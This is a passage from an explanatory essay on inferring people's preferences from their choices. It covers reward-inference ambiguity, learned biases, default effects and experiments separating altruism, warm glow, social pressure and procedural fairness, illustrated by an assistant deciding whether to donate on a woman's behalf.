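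The anti-rational pair is one example of a general method. The method reverses the sign of every reward in the woman's true reward function and replaces her true planner with one that reverses the signs back, then does what the true planner would do. The two reversals cancel, so her behaviour stays the same. On this account, she wants the food bank to have less money and keeps failing to achieve that.

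Observing the person in a second environment doesn't resolve this ambiguity, although it helped with the ambiguity from reward shaping. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer sees what the person would do in every state, and a planner that can do anything in one environment can do anything in another. The ambiguity can also lead to high regret, which is the value lost by not following the best plan for the true reward function. If every reward function remains possible, then whatever an assistant does, its regret under at least one of them is at least half of the worst possible regret.

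### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, doesn't rule out the explanation that the woman wants to harm the food bank and always fails. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something.

If a pair fits the behaviour, running its planner on its reward function reproduces that behaviour. So no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The three pairs in the table consist of the behaviour plus a few lines of code, so they are close to the simplest possible.

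A sensible account of the woman would also have to specify which of her actions were mistakes and how large each mistake was. For example, seeing an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would include that difference and many others like it. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and sometimes change their own minds about it, so an account of a person's mistakes contains information that their behaviour does not.

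Reversing all the signs takes only a few extra symbols, so favouring simpler explanations can't distinguish a sensible reward function from its exact opposite. This result is stronger than the other one, because it is only a conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than those in the table. The conjecture is supported by examples and by the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. Both results also depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the true pair had the shortest program. Counting computing time as well as program length doesn't help, since an indifferent planner takes no longer to run than the behaviour itself.

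These problems arise when an analyst accepts that people are irrational in unknown ways and hopes that enough data will reveal both their goals and their errors. Fixing the planner in advance, for example by assuming logit choice, avoids them.

### Three ways to choose between the pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves respond by adding "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. We all make such assumptions. Nobody who saw the woman at the collection table would suspect her of trying to starve the neighbourhood, because we assume that people usually act to serve their goals. People agree about such cases far more often than they would by chance, so they must share assumptions that did not come from behaviour alone.

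Behaviour can't confirm these assumptions, and people disagree about them most in the cases where an assistant would most need guidance. Most would say that someone who forgets her own charity appeal has made a mistake, but they may disagree about someone who gives more because a neighbour is watching. An AI system could try to learn the assumptions from people's judgements about one another, but judging is also behaviour, and the system would need a way to tell which judgements were mistaken.

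Another reply is to learn people's mistakes from tasks where their goals are known. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with simulated people moving around a grid of 196 squares, seven of which had rewards or penalties. Some gave in to nearby temptations, some planned only a few steps ahead, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. A neural network used 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards to learn how they planned, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. Planning with the inferred rewards earned 89.5% of the possible maximum on average, compared with 79.7% when the network assumed logit choice and 67.0% when it assumed perfect rationality.

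Shah and colleagues also tried learning the planner and the rewards together, with no known rewards. The result was 86.4% when the network started as a model of a rational planner and then adjusted, but 2.6% without that starting point. Most of the result therefore depended on assuming that people are roughly rational, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

The network also planned less accurately than an exact formula. With a perfectly rational simulated person, the formula earned 98.1% and the network 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. Their results support this conclusion for simulated people who made no random errors. But with an overconfident person who also made random (logit) errors, the network earned 79.2%, while the exact formula, which wrongly assumed near-perfect rationality, earned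 only 8.7%.

Shah and colleagues tested no real people, and their method assumes that a person plans in the same way in every task. They call this a strong assumption, since people probably use different rules of thumb for different tasks. For example, someone who misjudges odds at cards may judge a charity accurately. Somebody must also decide which goals are known, which is itself a normative assumption.

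A known bias can even help an observer infer preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a dangerous hole with a different reward on each side. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so her behaviour doesn't show which is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

The third reply is to define preferences by what goes on inside a person, such as which outcomes she treats as better or worse in her mental model of the situation. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob is betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his betting that he holds the winning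 cards.

If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below one half. Both programs call, but we can tell from their code that they have different goals. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to observers who see nothing but behaviour.

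However, reading the code works only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance, and human brains have no such labels. The woman's brain also represents other people's wants and opinions, including what her neighbour thinks of her, so a researcher would have to decide which evaluations were her own. Even then, the researcher would have to assume that the evaluations in her mental model reflect what she really wants.

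### People who follow the default

Economists have made progress on one common kind of mistake using fairly modest normative assumptions. People often accept whichever option takes effect if they do nothing, so their choices depend on the default. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows what such choices can still reveal about a population's preferences.

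Suppose 60% of people choose A when A is the default and 40% choose A when B is the default. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

1. The default doesn't change which option a person prefers.
2. Which default people face is unrelated to how they would choose, as when an experimenter assigns defaults at random.
3. Anyone who would choose the same option under both defaults prefers that option.
4. A default may draw people towards an option but never drives anyone away from it.

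When B is the default, 40% of people choose A anyway. By the fourth assumption they would also choose A if it were the default, so they are consistent, and by the third they prefer A. In the same way, the 40% who choose B when A is the default consistently prefer B. The remaining 20% follow the default, so their choices don't show what they prefer. The share of the population that prefers A is therefore between 40%, if none of these people prefer A, and 60%, if all of them do. These bounds hold even though each person made only one choice and we don't know exactly who the consistent choosers are.

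Without the fourth assumption, the same figures could arise if 60% of people always followed the default and the other 40% always did the opposite. Nobody would then be choosing consistently, and the share preferring A could be anything from zero to 100%.

The third assumption fails when a mistake affects people under both defaults. Goldin and Reck give the example of people who put too much weight on the present. If they take a small payment now over a larger one later whichever is the default, the method will count this as their preference. False beliefs would cause the same problem. Someone who wrongly distrusts the assistant will refuse its offer under either default, so the method would count refusing as their preference.

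To narrow the range further, an analyst needs to know how people who follow the default differ from those who don't. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) points out that if both groups have the same preferences, the consistent choosers' preferences represent everyone's, which gives 50% in this example. But people may follow a default because little is at stake for them, and the stakes may be related to which option they prefer. In pension data from a large employer, Goldin and Reck found that employees' preferences for joining the plan were strongly related to their sensitivity to the default. They suggest comparing people with similar characteristics, or changing how carefully people choose without changing what they want, for example by making some memorise a ten-digit number first.

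These results are about populations, so an assistant that serves one woman doesn't learn from them whether she chooses consistently. But it can learn something by changing its own default. If it sends the money only when she agrees, she can decline by ignoring the message. If it instead sends the money unless she objects, she has to act deliberately to decline, so inattention is a much less likely explanation for an objection.

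### When the model is slightly wrong

Even a good model of people's beliefs and mistakes will be a little inaccurate. Skalse and Abate prove that, under the standard models, an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the transition law can cause a large error in the inferred reward function.

The commuter example shows why. Her true discount factor is 0.90, and setting off for the park is worth 1.8 more to her than taking the bus. If the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.91, one reward function that fits gives her 0 for taking the bus, −180.2 for setting off and 200 for being in the park, because −180.2 + 0.91 × 200 = 1.8. With her true discount factor, the same reward function makes setting off worth −180.2 + 0.90 × 200 = −0.2, which is less than the bus. An assistant that used this reward function with the correct discount factor would therefore send her by bus.

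A small error about the gate has a similar effect. Suppose the analyst uses the right discount factor but thinks the gate is always open, when it is shut one morning in a hundred. A reward of −178.2 for setting off and 200 for the park seems to fit, since setting off would then be worth −178.2 + 0.9 × 200 = 1.8. With the true odds, it is worth −178.2 + 0.9 × 0.99 × 200 = 0, no better than the bus.

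With a correct model, shaping would have left the best route unchanged. With a slightly wrong model, the same shaping has a real effect, which grows with the size of the shaping. The rewards in these functions are implausibly large for a walk to work, and an analyst could exclude them by limiting the size of rewards. That would reduce the possible damage, but the limit would be another assumption that behaviour can't confirm.

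The theorems describe the worst case, not what usually happens. Skalse and Abate note that *Human irrationality* found large errors in practice when the model of behaviour was wrong, and smaller errors as the model improved. They also mention a study in which a wrong assumption about the options people were choosing from was sometimes catastrophic.

### Watching someone who is still learning

Some behaviour looks mistaken because the person hasn't yet found out what she likes. A viewer may try many kinds of film before discovering that she enjoys thrillers, so her early choices are weak evidence of her tastes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can infer from such a person's choices without seeing how much she enjoyed each film.

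A no-regret learner's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero, so in the long run she does about as well as if she had always chosen the best option. An observer who assumes that her last choice is the best option can predict it nearly as well as she can find it. But her choices may reveal nothing about the other options. If she watches only thrillers from the start, she may love thrillers and hate everything else, or she may like all films equally. She has no regret in either case, and no method of inference can tell from her choices which is true.

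A logit learner chooses at random, with probabilities set by her current estimates of how good each option is, and those estimates approach the truth. She still sometimes chooses worse options, so an observer can again infer the gaps in reward from her error rate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who counts her choices can recover the rewards with increasing accuracy, up to a normalisation. The guarantee holds only after she has tried every option, and it requires the observer to know how noisy her choices are. It also assumes that she eventually learns her own rewards correctly, which they acknowledge is unrealistic for people with limited abilities.

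A woman who distrusts the assistant and never lets it send money won't find out whether the money would arrive. She could refuse for years without becoming any better informed, so an observer shouldn't assume that a long record of refusals reflects her settled preferences.

### When finding out takes effort

People may also skip examining their options because it is tedious. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) reports an experiment in which 2,135 people chose between lotteries or took a fixed alternative. More people took the alternative when the lotteries were harder to work out. An analyst who assumed these people had compared every option would wrongly conclude that they disliked the lotteries. Declining the assistant's offer is a similar alternative, because the woman then doesn't have to check where the money would go.

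Lipnowski and Ravid (2022) prove in *Predicting Choice from Information Costs* that knowing how much effort learning takes does not, by itself, place any testable restriction on what people choose. The analyst must also restrict how the value of each action depends on the state of the world. The ice-cream seller's bets were ambiguous because this dependence was unknown.

Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, ask whether better incentives could reveal the preferences people would have if they were informed. A standard way to measure how much people value a product is to ask each person for the most she would pay, draw a price at random, and sell her the product at that price if it is below her figure. She does best by stating her true value if she knows it, but if she doesn't, she may have little reason to find out, since a more careful answer may gain her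 only a few pounds.

Their solution is to add a bet in which participants predict the average figure before stating their own, with a large bonus for accurate predictions. If participants share a mistaken impression of the product, anyone who examines it more closely can predict the average better. This gives them a reason to keep learning until their remaining errors are unrelated to one another, and in a large group such errors cancel out. In favourable cases, the average figure then equals the average value informed people would report. Otherwise, it is still at least as accurate as an estimate by someone who knew the participants' initial beliefs but asked them nothing.

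The method recovers an average and little else. Suppose half of customers would value a product at £20 once they knew it and half at nothing, but none of them yet knows which group they are in. If everyone states £10, the average is right, but it looks as if nobody would pay £15, when half of them eventually would. Camara and colleagues prove that no scheme of incentives can offer a comparable guarantee for statistics such as the number of buyers at a given price. This is a serious limitation for an assistant, which needs to know what a particular person would want and can learn little about that from an average.

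### Guaranteeing the transfer

In the food bank case, we can test whether the woman declined only because she thought the £20 might not arrive. Suppose the assistant guarantees that it will, with the food bank confirming receipt and the bank refunding her if anything goes wrong. If that belief was her only reason, she should no longer mind who sends the money.

Before the guarantee, she gave the money herself 75% of the time, which corresponds to a utility difference of 1.10 with a noise scale of 1. If the figure falls to 50% after the guarantee, doubt about delivery accounts for the whole difference, and if it stays at 75%, doubt accounts for none of it. If it falls to 60%, the remaining difference is log(60/40) = 0.41, so doubt accounted for about 0.69 of the original 1.10 and something else for the rest. These calculations are valid if the guarantee changes only her belief about delivery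 and leaves her choices as noisy as before.

She also has to believe the guarantee. If she distrusts the assistant, she may also distrust its promises, and then we couldn't infer anything about warm glow from her continued refusals. The assistant could ask her what she believes, or let her see several small transfers arrive first. A long explanation of the guarantee could backfire by making the offer more tedious to check. She may also suspect something that a guarantee of delivery doesn't address, such as that the assistant will share her bank details.

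The assistant can combine the guarantee with a change of default, so that the money is sent unless she objects. If she believes the guarantee, has seen transfers arrive and still objects, neither doubt about delivery nor inattention explains her objection well. She may still have other reasons, such as warm glow or wanting to decide for herself.

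## Test for concern for others

Suppose the woman no longer doubts that her £20 will reach the food bank, and she still gives it away. This suggests an other-regarding preference, one that depends on what happens to other people, but it doesn't show what the preference is about. She may want the food bank's clients to eat better, dislike having so much more than they do, or want to repay the food bank for once feeding her. Warm glow and her neighbour's approval also remain possible explanations, and neither requires her to care about the clients.

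Economists separate these motives by changing something that matters under one explanation but not under another, such as the price of giving or the amount other people give.

### Giving at different prices

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) first asked whether people's giving fits any utility function. They used the dictator game, in which one person divides money with a stranger who has no say. Their 176 economics students divided tokens that were worth different amounts to the two people. In one decision, each of 40 tokens was worth three points to the student and one to the stranger, so the student gave up three points for each point the stranger received. In another, the values were reversed, so the student gave up only a third of a point for each point the stranger received. Most students made eight such decisions and some made eleven. Each point was worth 10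 cents, and the experimenters paid out one decision chosen at random.

By varying the price, Andreoni and Miller could look for cycles like the one in the shopper's choices of apples and loaves. Only 18 students made any inconsistent choices, and only three made seriously inconsistent ones. The decisions gave the students enough chances to contradict themselves for this result to be informative. When a computer chose at random, 78% of its simulated students were inconsistent over eight decisions and 95% over eleven.

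The students' preferences varied widely. Forty kept everything at every price, 25 always gave themselves and the stranger equal payoffs, and 11 gave the tokens to whoever got more points from them. Most of the others came close to one of these patterns. Six of the 11 kept everything when tokens were worth the same to both people, so they would have looked selfish in an ordinary dictator game.

Some students also disliked other people's gains. In a separate task, for example, a student held 10 points and the stranger held 130, and the student set the value of each point, from 0 to 10 cents. At 10 cents, the student would earn $1 and the stranger $13. Eight of the 34 students who did this task sometimes chose a lower value, giving up some of their own money so that the stranger would lose more.

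Consistency shows that a utility function could have produced the choices, but it doesn't show what the student cared about. The stranger received only what the student passed on, so the stranger's gain and the size of the student's gift were always equal. A student who cared about the gain could make the same choices at every price as one who cared about the gift. A student who always split the money equally may have disliked inequality or wanted to avoid looking mean.

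### Being behind and being ahead

Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), offer a simple model of people who dislike inequality. If a person gets x and someone else gets y, her utility is

U = x − α max(y − x, 0) − β max(x − y, 0)

She loses α for each pound she is behind and β for each pound she is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind is at least as bad as being ahead, so β is no larger than α, and that β is at least zero and less than one. Someone with a β of one would be willing to throw away a pound just to reduce her lead by a pound.

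We can estimate α, the weight a person puts on getting less than someone else, from the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder a share s of some money, and if the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Accepting a share below one half gives the responder a utility of s − α(1 − 2s), and rejecting gives zero, so she rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α). If she rejects offers below 25% of the money and accepts those above, her α is 0.5, because 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.

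The dictator game identifies β much less precisely. Each pound a dictator gives away costs her one pound and reduces her lead by two, so giving is worthwhile if 2β is greater than one. In this model she gives half if β is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below 0.5. Her split shows only whether her β is above or below 0.5, so β is only partially identified.

Changing the price would narrow the range. If giving the other person £1 costs her £p, the gift reduces her lead by 1 + p pounds, so she gives when β is above p/(1 + p). If she shares when p is 1/3 but keeps everything when p is 1/2, her β must be between 1/4 and 1/3.

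The model predicts that dictators will give half or nothing, unless β is exactly 0.5, but some give amounts in between. Fehr and Schmidt conclude that for a fair number of people, the dislike of being ahead isn't linear. The α and β that an analyst calculates for these people depend on an assumption of linearity that doesn't fit their choices.

### What offers and rejections leave open

In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt review, 71% of proposers' offers were between 40% and 50% of the money being divided. A generous proposer might make such an offer, but so would a selfish one who expected the responder to reject anything lower.

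Suppose a proposer has £10 to divide and can offer £4, which the responder will certainly accept, or £2, which the responder may reject. A selfish proposer who thinks £2 has a 70% chance of acceptance expects £5.60 from offering it, so she offers £4 and keeps a certain £6. A second proposer dislikes getting more than the responder, with a β of 0.4, and thinks the chance is 90%. Offering £4 is worth 6 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2 to her, and offering £2 is worth 0.9 × (8 − 0.4 × 6) = 5.04, so she also offers £4. If she were selfish and had the same belief, she would expect £7.20 from offering £2 and would offer that instead.

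The economist Charles Manski made the general point that choices in simple bargaining games can't identify how people decide separately from what they believe, and Castillo, Cross and Freer restate it. Castillo and colleagues show that behaviour in these games becomes testable once the analyst places some restrictions on preferences. An analyst can also ask proposers what they expect, or use the dictator game, where the recipient can't reject the offer.

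Responders have already seen the offer, so they don't have to guess what will happen. But they also know who made it, and may reject a low offer to punish the proposer. This is an example of reciprocity, which *Why social preferences matter* defines as responding to friendly or hostile actions even without expecting material gain. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that intentions matter, but they left them out of their model because a theory that includes them is much harder to apply, especially to markets and large groups.

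An experimenter can remove the intention behind an offer while keeping the offer the same. In *When social outcomes aren't fair* (1995), Sally Blount asked responders for the smallest offer they would accept. They accepted less when a random device set the offer than when it came from a person who would profit from a low one. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003), Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher kept the human proposer and varied what else the proposer could have offered. Responders rejected the same 20% share more often when the proposer could have split the money equally than when there was no real alternative. Some still rejected it when there was no alternative, which a dislike of having less than the proposer can explain but a wish to punish bad intentions can't.

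Both motives can therefore contribute to a single rejection. Suppose our responder rejects offers below 25% from a person but only those below 10% from a random device. The second threshold implies an α of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, so the original figure of 0.5 was four times too high as a measure of how much she dislikes being behind. (She may also care whether the device gave everyone a fair chance, which is a preference about procedures.)

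Measuring reciprocity directly requires more information, because how kind an action is depends on what the person taking it expected to happen. Dhaene and Bouckaert (2007), in *Sequential Reciprocity in Two-Player, Two-Stage Games*, asked players what they expected others to do and what they thought others expected of them. About 80% of first movers did what would earn them the most money, what a theory of reciprocity predicted, or both. Most of the remaining 20% were kinder than the theory could explain. When self-interest and reciprocity lead to the same action, knowing a player's beliefs doesn't show which motive she acted on.

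### Separating altruism from warm glow

Economists call someone a pure altruist if she cares about her own spending and the total a charity receives, but not about who provides the money. The crowding-out test checks for this by taxing a donor and giving the tax to the charity.

Suppose a donor has £100 and gives £30 to a charity that gets £50 from other people. She keeps £70 and the charity receives £80. The government then taxes her £10 and passes it on to the charity. If she cuts her gift to £20, she again keeps £70 and the charity again receives £80. A pure altruist chose that combination before and can still have it, so she cuts her gift by the full £10. A warm-glow giver also values her own gift, and paying a tax gives her no warm glow, so she cuts her gift by less.

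Most laboratory experiments have found that people cut their gifts by less than the full tax, and researchers have usually concluded that donors have both motives. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, show that this doesn't follow from a single measurement. They use the utility function

U = (1 − a − b) ln x + a ln G + b ln g

where x is what the donor keeps, G is the charity's total and g is her own gift. The logarithms make each extra dollar matter less than the one before. The weight a measures altruism and b measures warm glow.

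Suppose a donor has $40, other people give $10, and she cuts her gift by 80 cents for each dollar of tax. Weights of 0.40 on altruism and 0.10 on warm glow fit this behaviour, as do weights of 0.35 on each, or zero on altruism and 0.80 on warm glow. In the last case, she always gives away 80% of what she has, so each dollar of tax reduces her gift by 80 cents.

A second test at a higher level of giving by others distinguishes these donors. If other people give $60, the formula implies that the donor with weights of 0.40 and 0.10 cuts her gift by only about 35 cents per dollar of tax. The charity has more money, so an extra dollar matters less to her, and warm glow accounts for more of her decision. The donor who feels only warm glow still cuts her gift by 80 cents per dollar.

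Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues ran both tests with 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh. They paired each student with a different child whose home had suffered a serious fire. A foundation paid a fixed amount towards books for the child, and the student could add to it from an endowment of $40 or $46. Nobody else was giving the child books, so the student controlled the final total. The experimenters imitated a $6 tax by reducing the endowment from $46 to $40 and raising the foundation's gift by $6.

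When the foundation started at $4, students cut their gifts by 97% of the tax, which is statistically indistinguishable from the full amount. When it started at $28, they cut them by 82%. From the first test alone, the researchers would have concluded that the students were pure altruists. The evidence for a true difference is only moderately strong, since a fall this large would occur about 7% of the time without one.

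A second comparison supports the same conclusion more firmly. Students reduced their gifts by 64 cents at the low level and 42 cents at the high level when the foundation gave an extra dollar without taking anything from them. People who cared only about their own act of giving would not have given less.

The researchers then estimated the weights at 0.594 for altruism and 0.021 for warm glow, so warm glow made up about 3% of the students' combined concern for giving. They could also fit the formula separately for 78 students, of whom 37 were pure altruists, 33 had both motives and eight felt only warm glow. An assistant that assumed the average weights for everyone would get those eight students' motives almost entirely wrong. However, six choices per student is little data for estimating two weights, and the estimates depend on the formula being right.

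Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to other causes, such as a donor's old university. They also cite an experiment by Catherine Eckel and colleagues in which people cut their gifts by the full amount of the tax or not at all, depending on how the experimenters described the tax.

The test also cannot distinguish between two of the original motives. Someone who wants the child to have books and someone who dislikes having more than the child both care only about the final amounts, so both cut their gifts by the full tax. Changing the price of giving can separate these motives, as it did for Andreoni and Miller's students. Students who wanted equality split the payoffs equally at every price, while those who wanted the largest total gave everything away when giving was cheap.

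### Generosity and pressure

The students who gave books chose anonymously, but many people give while someone is watching. Andreoni and Miller's students gave away about 23% of the money when tokens were worth the same to both people. Andreoni and Miller mention two other studies in which even the experimenters couldn't tell who had given what, and people gave 9% and 15% on average. The studies also differed in other ways, so this is only a rough indication of how much being observed matters.

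*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2006) tested whether people would be less generous if they had an excuse. In the basic game (described by Big Think), a person chooses between $5 for herself and $5 for a stranger, or $6 for herself and $1 for the stranger. Most people who know these payoffs take the $5. In the hidden-payoff version, the person knows her own payoffs but not which option is better for the stranger, though she can find out for free before she chooses.

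Anyone who would give up $1 so that the stranger could have $4 more should want to look at the stranger's payoffs. If taking $6 is also better for the stranger, she can take it, and otherwise she can take the $5. Yet about half of people in such experiments don't look, and people choose the selfish option more often than when the payoffs are visible from the start. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people behave fairly in the basic game mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

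Many later experiments have found the same pattern, although its size varies. Big Think reports a meta-analysis, led by Vu, of 22 studies with more than 6,000 participants. Not looking is also the default, so some people who don't look may simply be inattentive, like the employees who followed their pension plan's default.

Recent work suggests that people choose not to look for several reasons. In *I Didn't Know Either*, Hua (2025) told some participants that others usually looked and some that others usually didn't. Those who heard that others looked were more likely to look, as we would expect if people care about meeting a social standard. *Selective ignorance?* (2026) found that people who avoided learning their own payoffs tended to make more generous choices. An analyst therefore can't treat every refusal to look as a sign of selfishness.

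People may want to appear fair to others or to themselves. PsyPost's *New study across 20 countries suggests guilt, not shame, motivates generosity* describes an experiment by Catherine Molho and colleagues that used three versions of the dictator game to separate these motives. If guilt is the main motive, as the headline suggests, anonymity won't remove the pressure to give, because people still know what they did.

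These results describe groups, but an assistant needs to measure the effect in one person, and *Wigglers and the Willing* proposes a way to do this. The same person divides money first between herself and someone else, then between two other people, and finally between herself and someone else when she can plausibly deny responsibility. The second division shows what she considers fair when her own money isn't at stake. If she keeps more for herself in the third division than in the first, the difference measures how much of her earlier generosity was for appearances.

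*Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (DellaVigna, List and Malmendier, 2012) also provides evidence about pressure. Fundraisers were sent to 7,668 households near Chicago on behalf of a local children's hospital and a little-known charity from another state. Some households received no warning. Others found a flyer on the door the day before, giving the hour of the visit, and some flyers included a box to tick if they didn't want to be disturbed. People who enjoy giving should use the warning to make sure they are at home, while people who give under pressure should use it to avoid the visit.

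Without a flyer, 41% of households opened the door. The plain flyer reduced this share by 9%, and the flyer with the box reduced it by 23%. The plain flyer didn't change how many households gave, perhaps because some donors stayed in and others stayed out. The flyer with the box reduced the share that gave by 28% for the hospital and 40% for the other charity. Almost all of the reduction was in gifts of $10 or less.

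DellaVigna and colleagues considered other explanations. The flyer may have made the charities look less worthy, but that should have reduced large gifts as well. People may have wanted to give but disliked spending time with a fundraiser. They could then have given by post or online, but only one household did.

The estimates from the flyer with the box depend on few donors. AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Social Pressure on Charitable Giving in the United States* lists 1,070 households in that group, and at the rates above only a few dozen would have given. The conclusion that pressure matters is also based on the larger plain-flyer group, whose households opened the door less often.

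DellaVigna and colleagues used these results and a related experiment on the value of people's time to estimate that refusing a fundraiser in person felt as bad as losing $3.75 when the fundraiser was for the hospital and $1.44 when it was for the other charity. They also estimated that three quarters of the people approached had no altruism towards these charities, and that half of those who gave would have preferred to avoid the visit. On average, a visit for the hospital left a household the equivalent of $1.10 worse off, while raising only 24 cents after costs.

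This experiment distinguishes people who like giving from people who dislike refusing. It wasn't designed to separate altruism from warm glow, because either motive would make a person welcome the visit. It also provides little evidence about gifts that people make without being asked. A household that avoided the fundraiser may have been giving generously to another charity.

### Acting for someone who gives

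A system that acts on people's behalf would need to act differently depending on which of these motives a person has. An automatic weekly gift would suit a pure altruist, who would get the result she wants without the effort. Someone who gives only for the warm glow would lose the money and get nothing she valued. Someone who gives under pressure would be even worse off if an assistant wrongly inferred from her doorstep donations that she loved the charity and set up a monthly payment. The assistant would serve her better by keeping fundraisers away.

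The difference between altruism and warm glow matters again when a system adds up several people's preferences. Suppose Ann and Ben both need a lift to hospital, an assistant can arrange only one, and the lift is worth 10 to each of them. Ben has no family, but Ann has three children, each of whom values her welfare half as much as their own. If the assistant adds up everyone's utility, Ann's lift is worth 10 + 3 × 5 = 25 and Ben's is worth 10. Ann gets the lift because more people care about her, although she needs it no more than Ben does.

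This is double counting, because the sum includes Ann's benefit once as her own and again through each child who cares about it. Jealousy makes the welfare of people whom others envy count for less. One solution is to add up only what each person gains for themselves. If Ann's illness would make her children lose sleep or working days, those losses are their own and still belong in the sum. Warm glow also belongs there, because it is a benefit to the giver. The system can apply this rule only if it has a measure of how much of each person's concern is altruism and how much is warm glow, which an ordinary record of gifts doesn't provide. Some people would also reject the rule because it leaves out something the children really want, so the decision to use it requires a moral judgement.

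### A crowding-out test for the food bank

We can apply the crowding-out test to the woman's £20. A large food bank gets so much from other donors that another £10 would hardly change what it can do. If she gives out of both altruism and warm glow, her response will therefore mostly reflect the warm glow, and her altruism will be hard to detect. The test would work better with a food hamper for one family that nobody else is paying for.

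Suppose she has £50 to spare each week and puts £20 of it towards the hamper. In one week, her employer takes £10 from her pay and adds it to the hamper. In another, a different donor adds £10 and her pay stays the same. The table shows what she would give under four explanations. The figures for the first three come from Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues' formula.

| Why she gives | Usual week | £10 of her pay goes to the hamper | Another donor adds £10 |
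|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism only | £20 | £10 | £14 |
| Three parts altruism, one part warm glow | £20 | about £12 | about £16 |
| Warm glow only | £20 | £16 | £20 |
| Habit | £20 | £20 | £20 |

All four explanations fit her usual gift, and each predicts a different pair of gifts in the other two weeks. As with the guarantee, the test works only if she believes the extra £10 reached the hamper.

Other explanations could still produce some of these figures. If she gives to impress her neighbour, who sees her gift but not the deduction from her pay, she may behave just like someone who gives for the warm glow. Letting her give in a sealed envelope would help separate these two motives. She may also resent her employer for spending her money without asking, and respond to that instead of to the family's needs.

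The week with another donor avoids the problem with her employer and helps show what the assistant should do while she is in hospital. If she gives less when someone else provides for the family, she cares at least partly about what the family receives, which is a reason for the assistant to send the money while she can't. If she gives £20 regardless, her gifts are no evidence that she would want the assistant to give on her behalf.

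## Test for concern for procedures

One explanation for the woman's refusal was that she thinks people ought to give gifts in person. That would be a procedural preference, a preference over how a given outcome comes about. To test for it, we first have to decide what counts as part of the outcome. We can then change the procedure, keep the outcome fixed and see whether she minds.

### The mother's coin

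A mother has a treat that she can't divide between her two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin for it than simply give it to either of them. The economist Mark Machina made this example famous in 1989, and *Equality of opportunity and the acceptability of outcome inequality* (Sugden and Wang, 2020) uses it to illustrate the idea that a random procedure can be fair. Peter Diamond had raised a similar problem in 1967.

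The mother's preference for the coin toss seems reasonable, but it violates expected utility if an outcome specifies only who gets the treat. Suppose she values Abigail getting it at 10 and Benjamin getting it at 10. The toss is then worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10, the same as giving it to either child outright. No other values would make the toss the best option, because an average can't be higher than both of the numbers in it.

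The philosopher John Broome's solution is to describe the outcomes more fully. If Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her, Benjamin has a complaint that he wouldn't have if Abigail had won a fair toss. These are different outcomes, so the mother can value them differently. If either child winning by a toss is worth 12 to her, the toss is also worth 12, and she hasn't violated expected utility theory.

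The fuller description also explains why she tosses only once. If the coin favours Abigail, Benjamin can ask for another toss, on the grounds that his mother prefers tossing to just giving Abigail the treat. But his mother wanted to avoid giving Abigail the treat without a fair toss, and Abigail has now won one.

With this solution, no choice can contradict the theory if any feature can be part of an outcome. The shopper who switched between apples and loaves seemed to contradict herself, but an analyst could say that apples bought in the first week and in the second were different goods. Broome therefore allows a distinction between two outcomes only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. This is another normative assumption, because somebody has to judge what is rational. An analyst can also list the relevant features before looking at the choices, so that the choices could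 at least contradict the list.

The fuller description also makes utilities harder to identify. We could place Bangkok on the traveller's scale because we could offer it for certain. We can't offer the mother a certain win for Abigail by a fair toss, because a toss that Abigail is certain to win isn't fair. We can therefore infer from the mother's choices only that the two toss outcomes are worth 12 on average. Each child's win could be worth 12, or Abigail's could be worth 14 and Benjamin's 10.

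### When the process changes the ranking

Amartya Sen distinguished between a culmination outcome, which is only the final result, and a comprehensive outcome, which includes the process that led to it. In one of his examples, a guest at a garden party would love the most comfortable chair and is delighted if the host leads her to it, but she won't rush to take it herself. Both routes would put her in the same chair, so a record of who sat where would not show that she cares how she gets it.

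Leaving the process out of the record can also make a consistent person look inconsistent. Suppose a woman applies for a job. She would rather get it than have her rival get it if the employer holds an open competition, but she would rather her rival got it if her uncle makes the appointment. A record of results alone would show her preferring each result to the other.

Martin Sandbu developed Sen's account and proposed a separability condition under which choices that reflect a concern for procedures stay consistent. Roughly, a person's ranking of outcomes must not depend on the procedure that produces them. The job applicant violates this condition. If a person satisfies it, an analyst can learn her ranking of outcomes under one procedure and use it under another. She may still accept a worse outcome for a better procedure, so the analyst must record the procedure whenever it differs between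 her options.

### Equal chances and equal results

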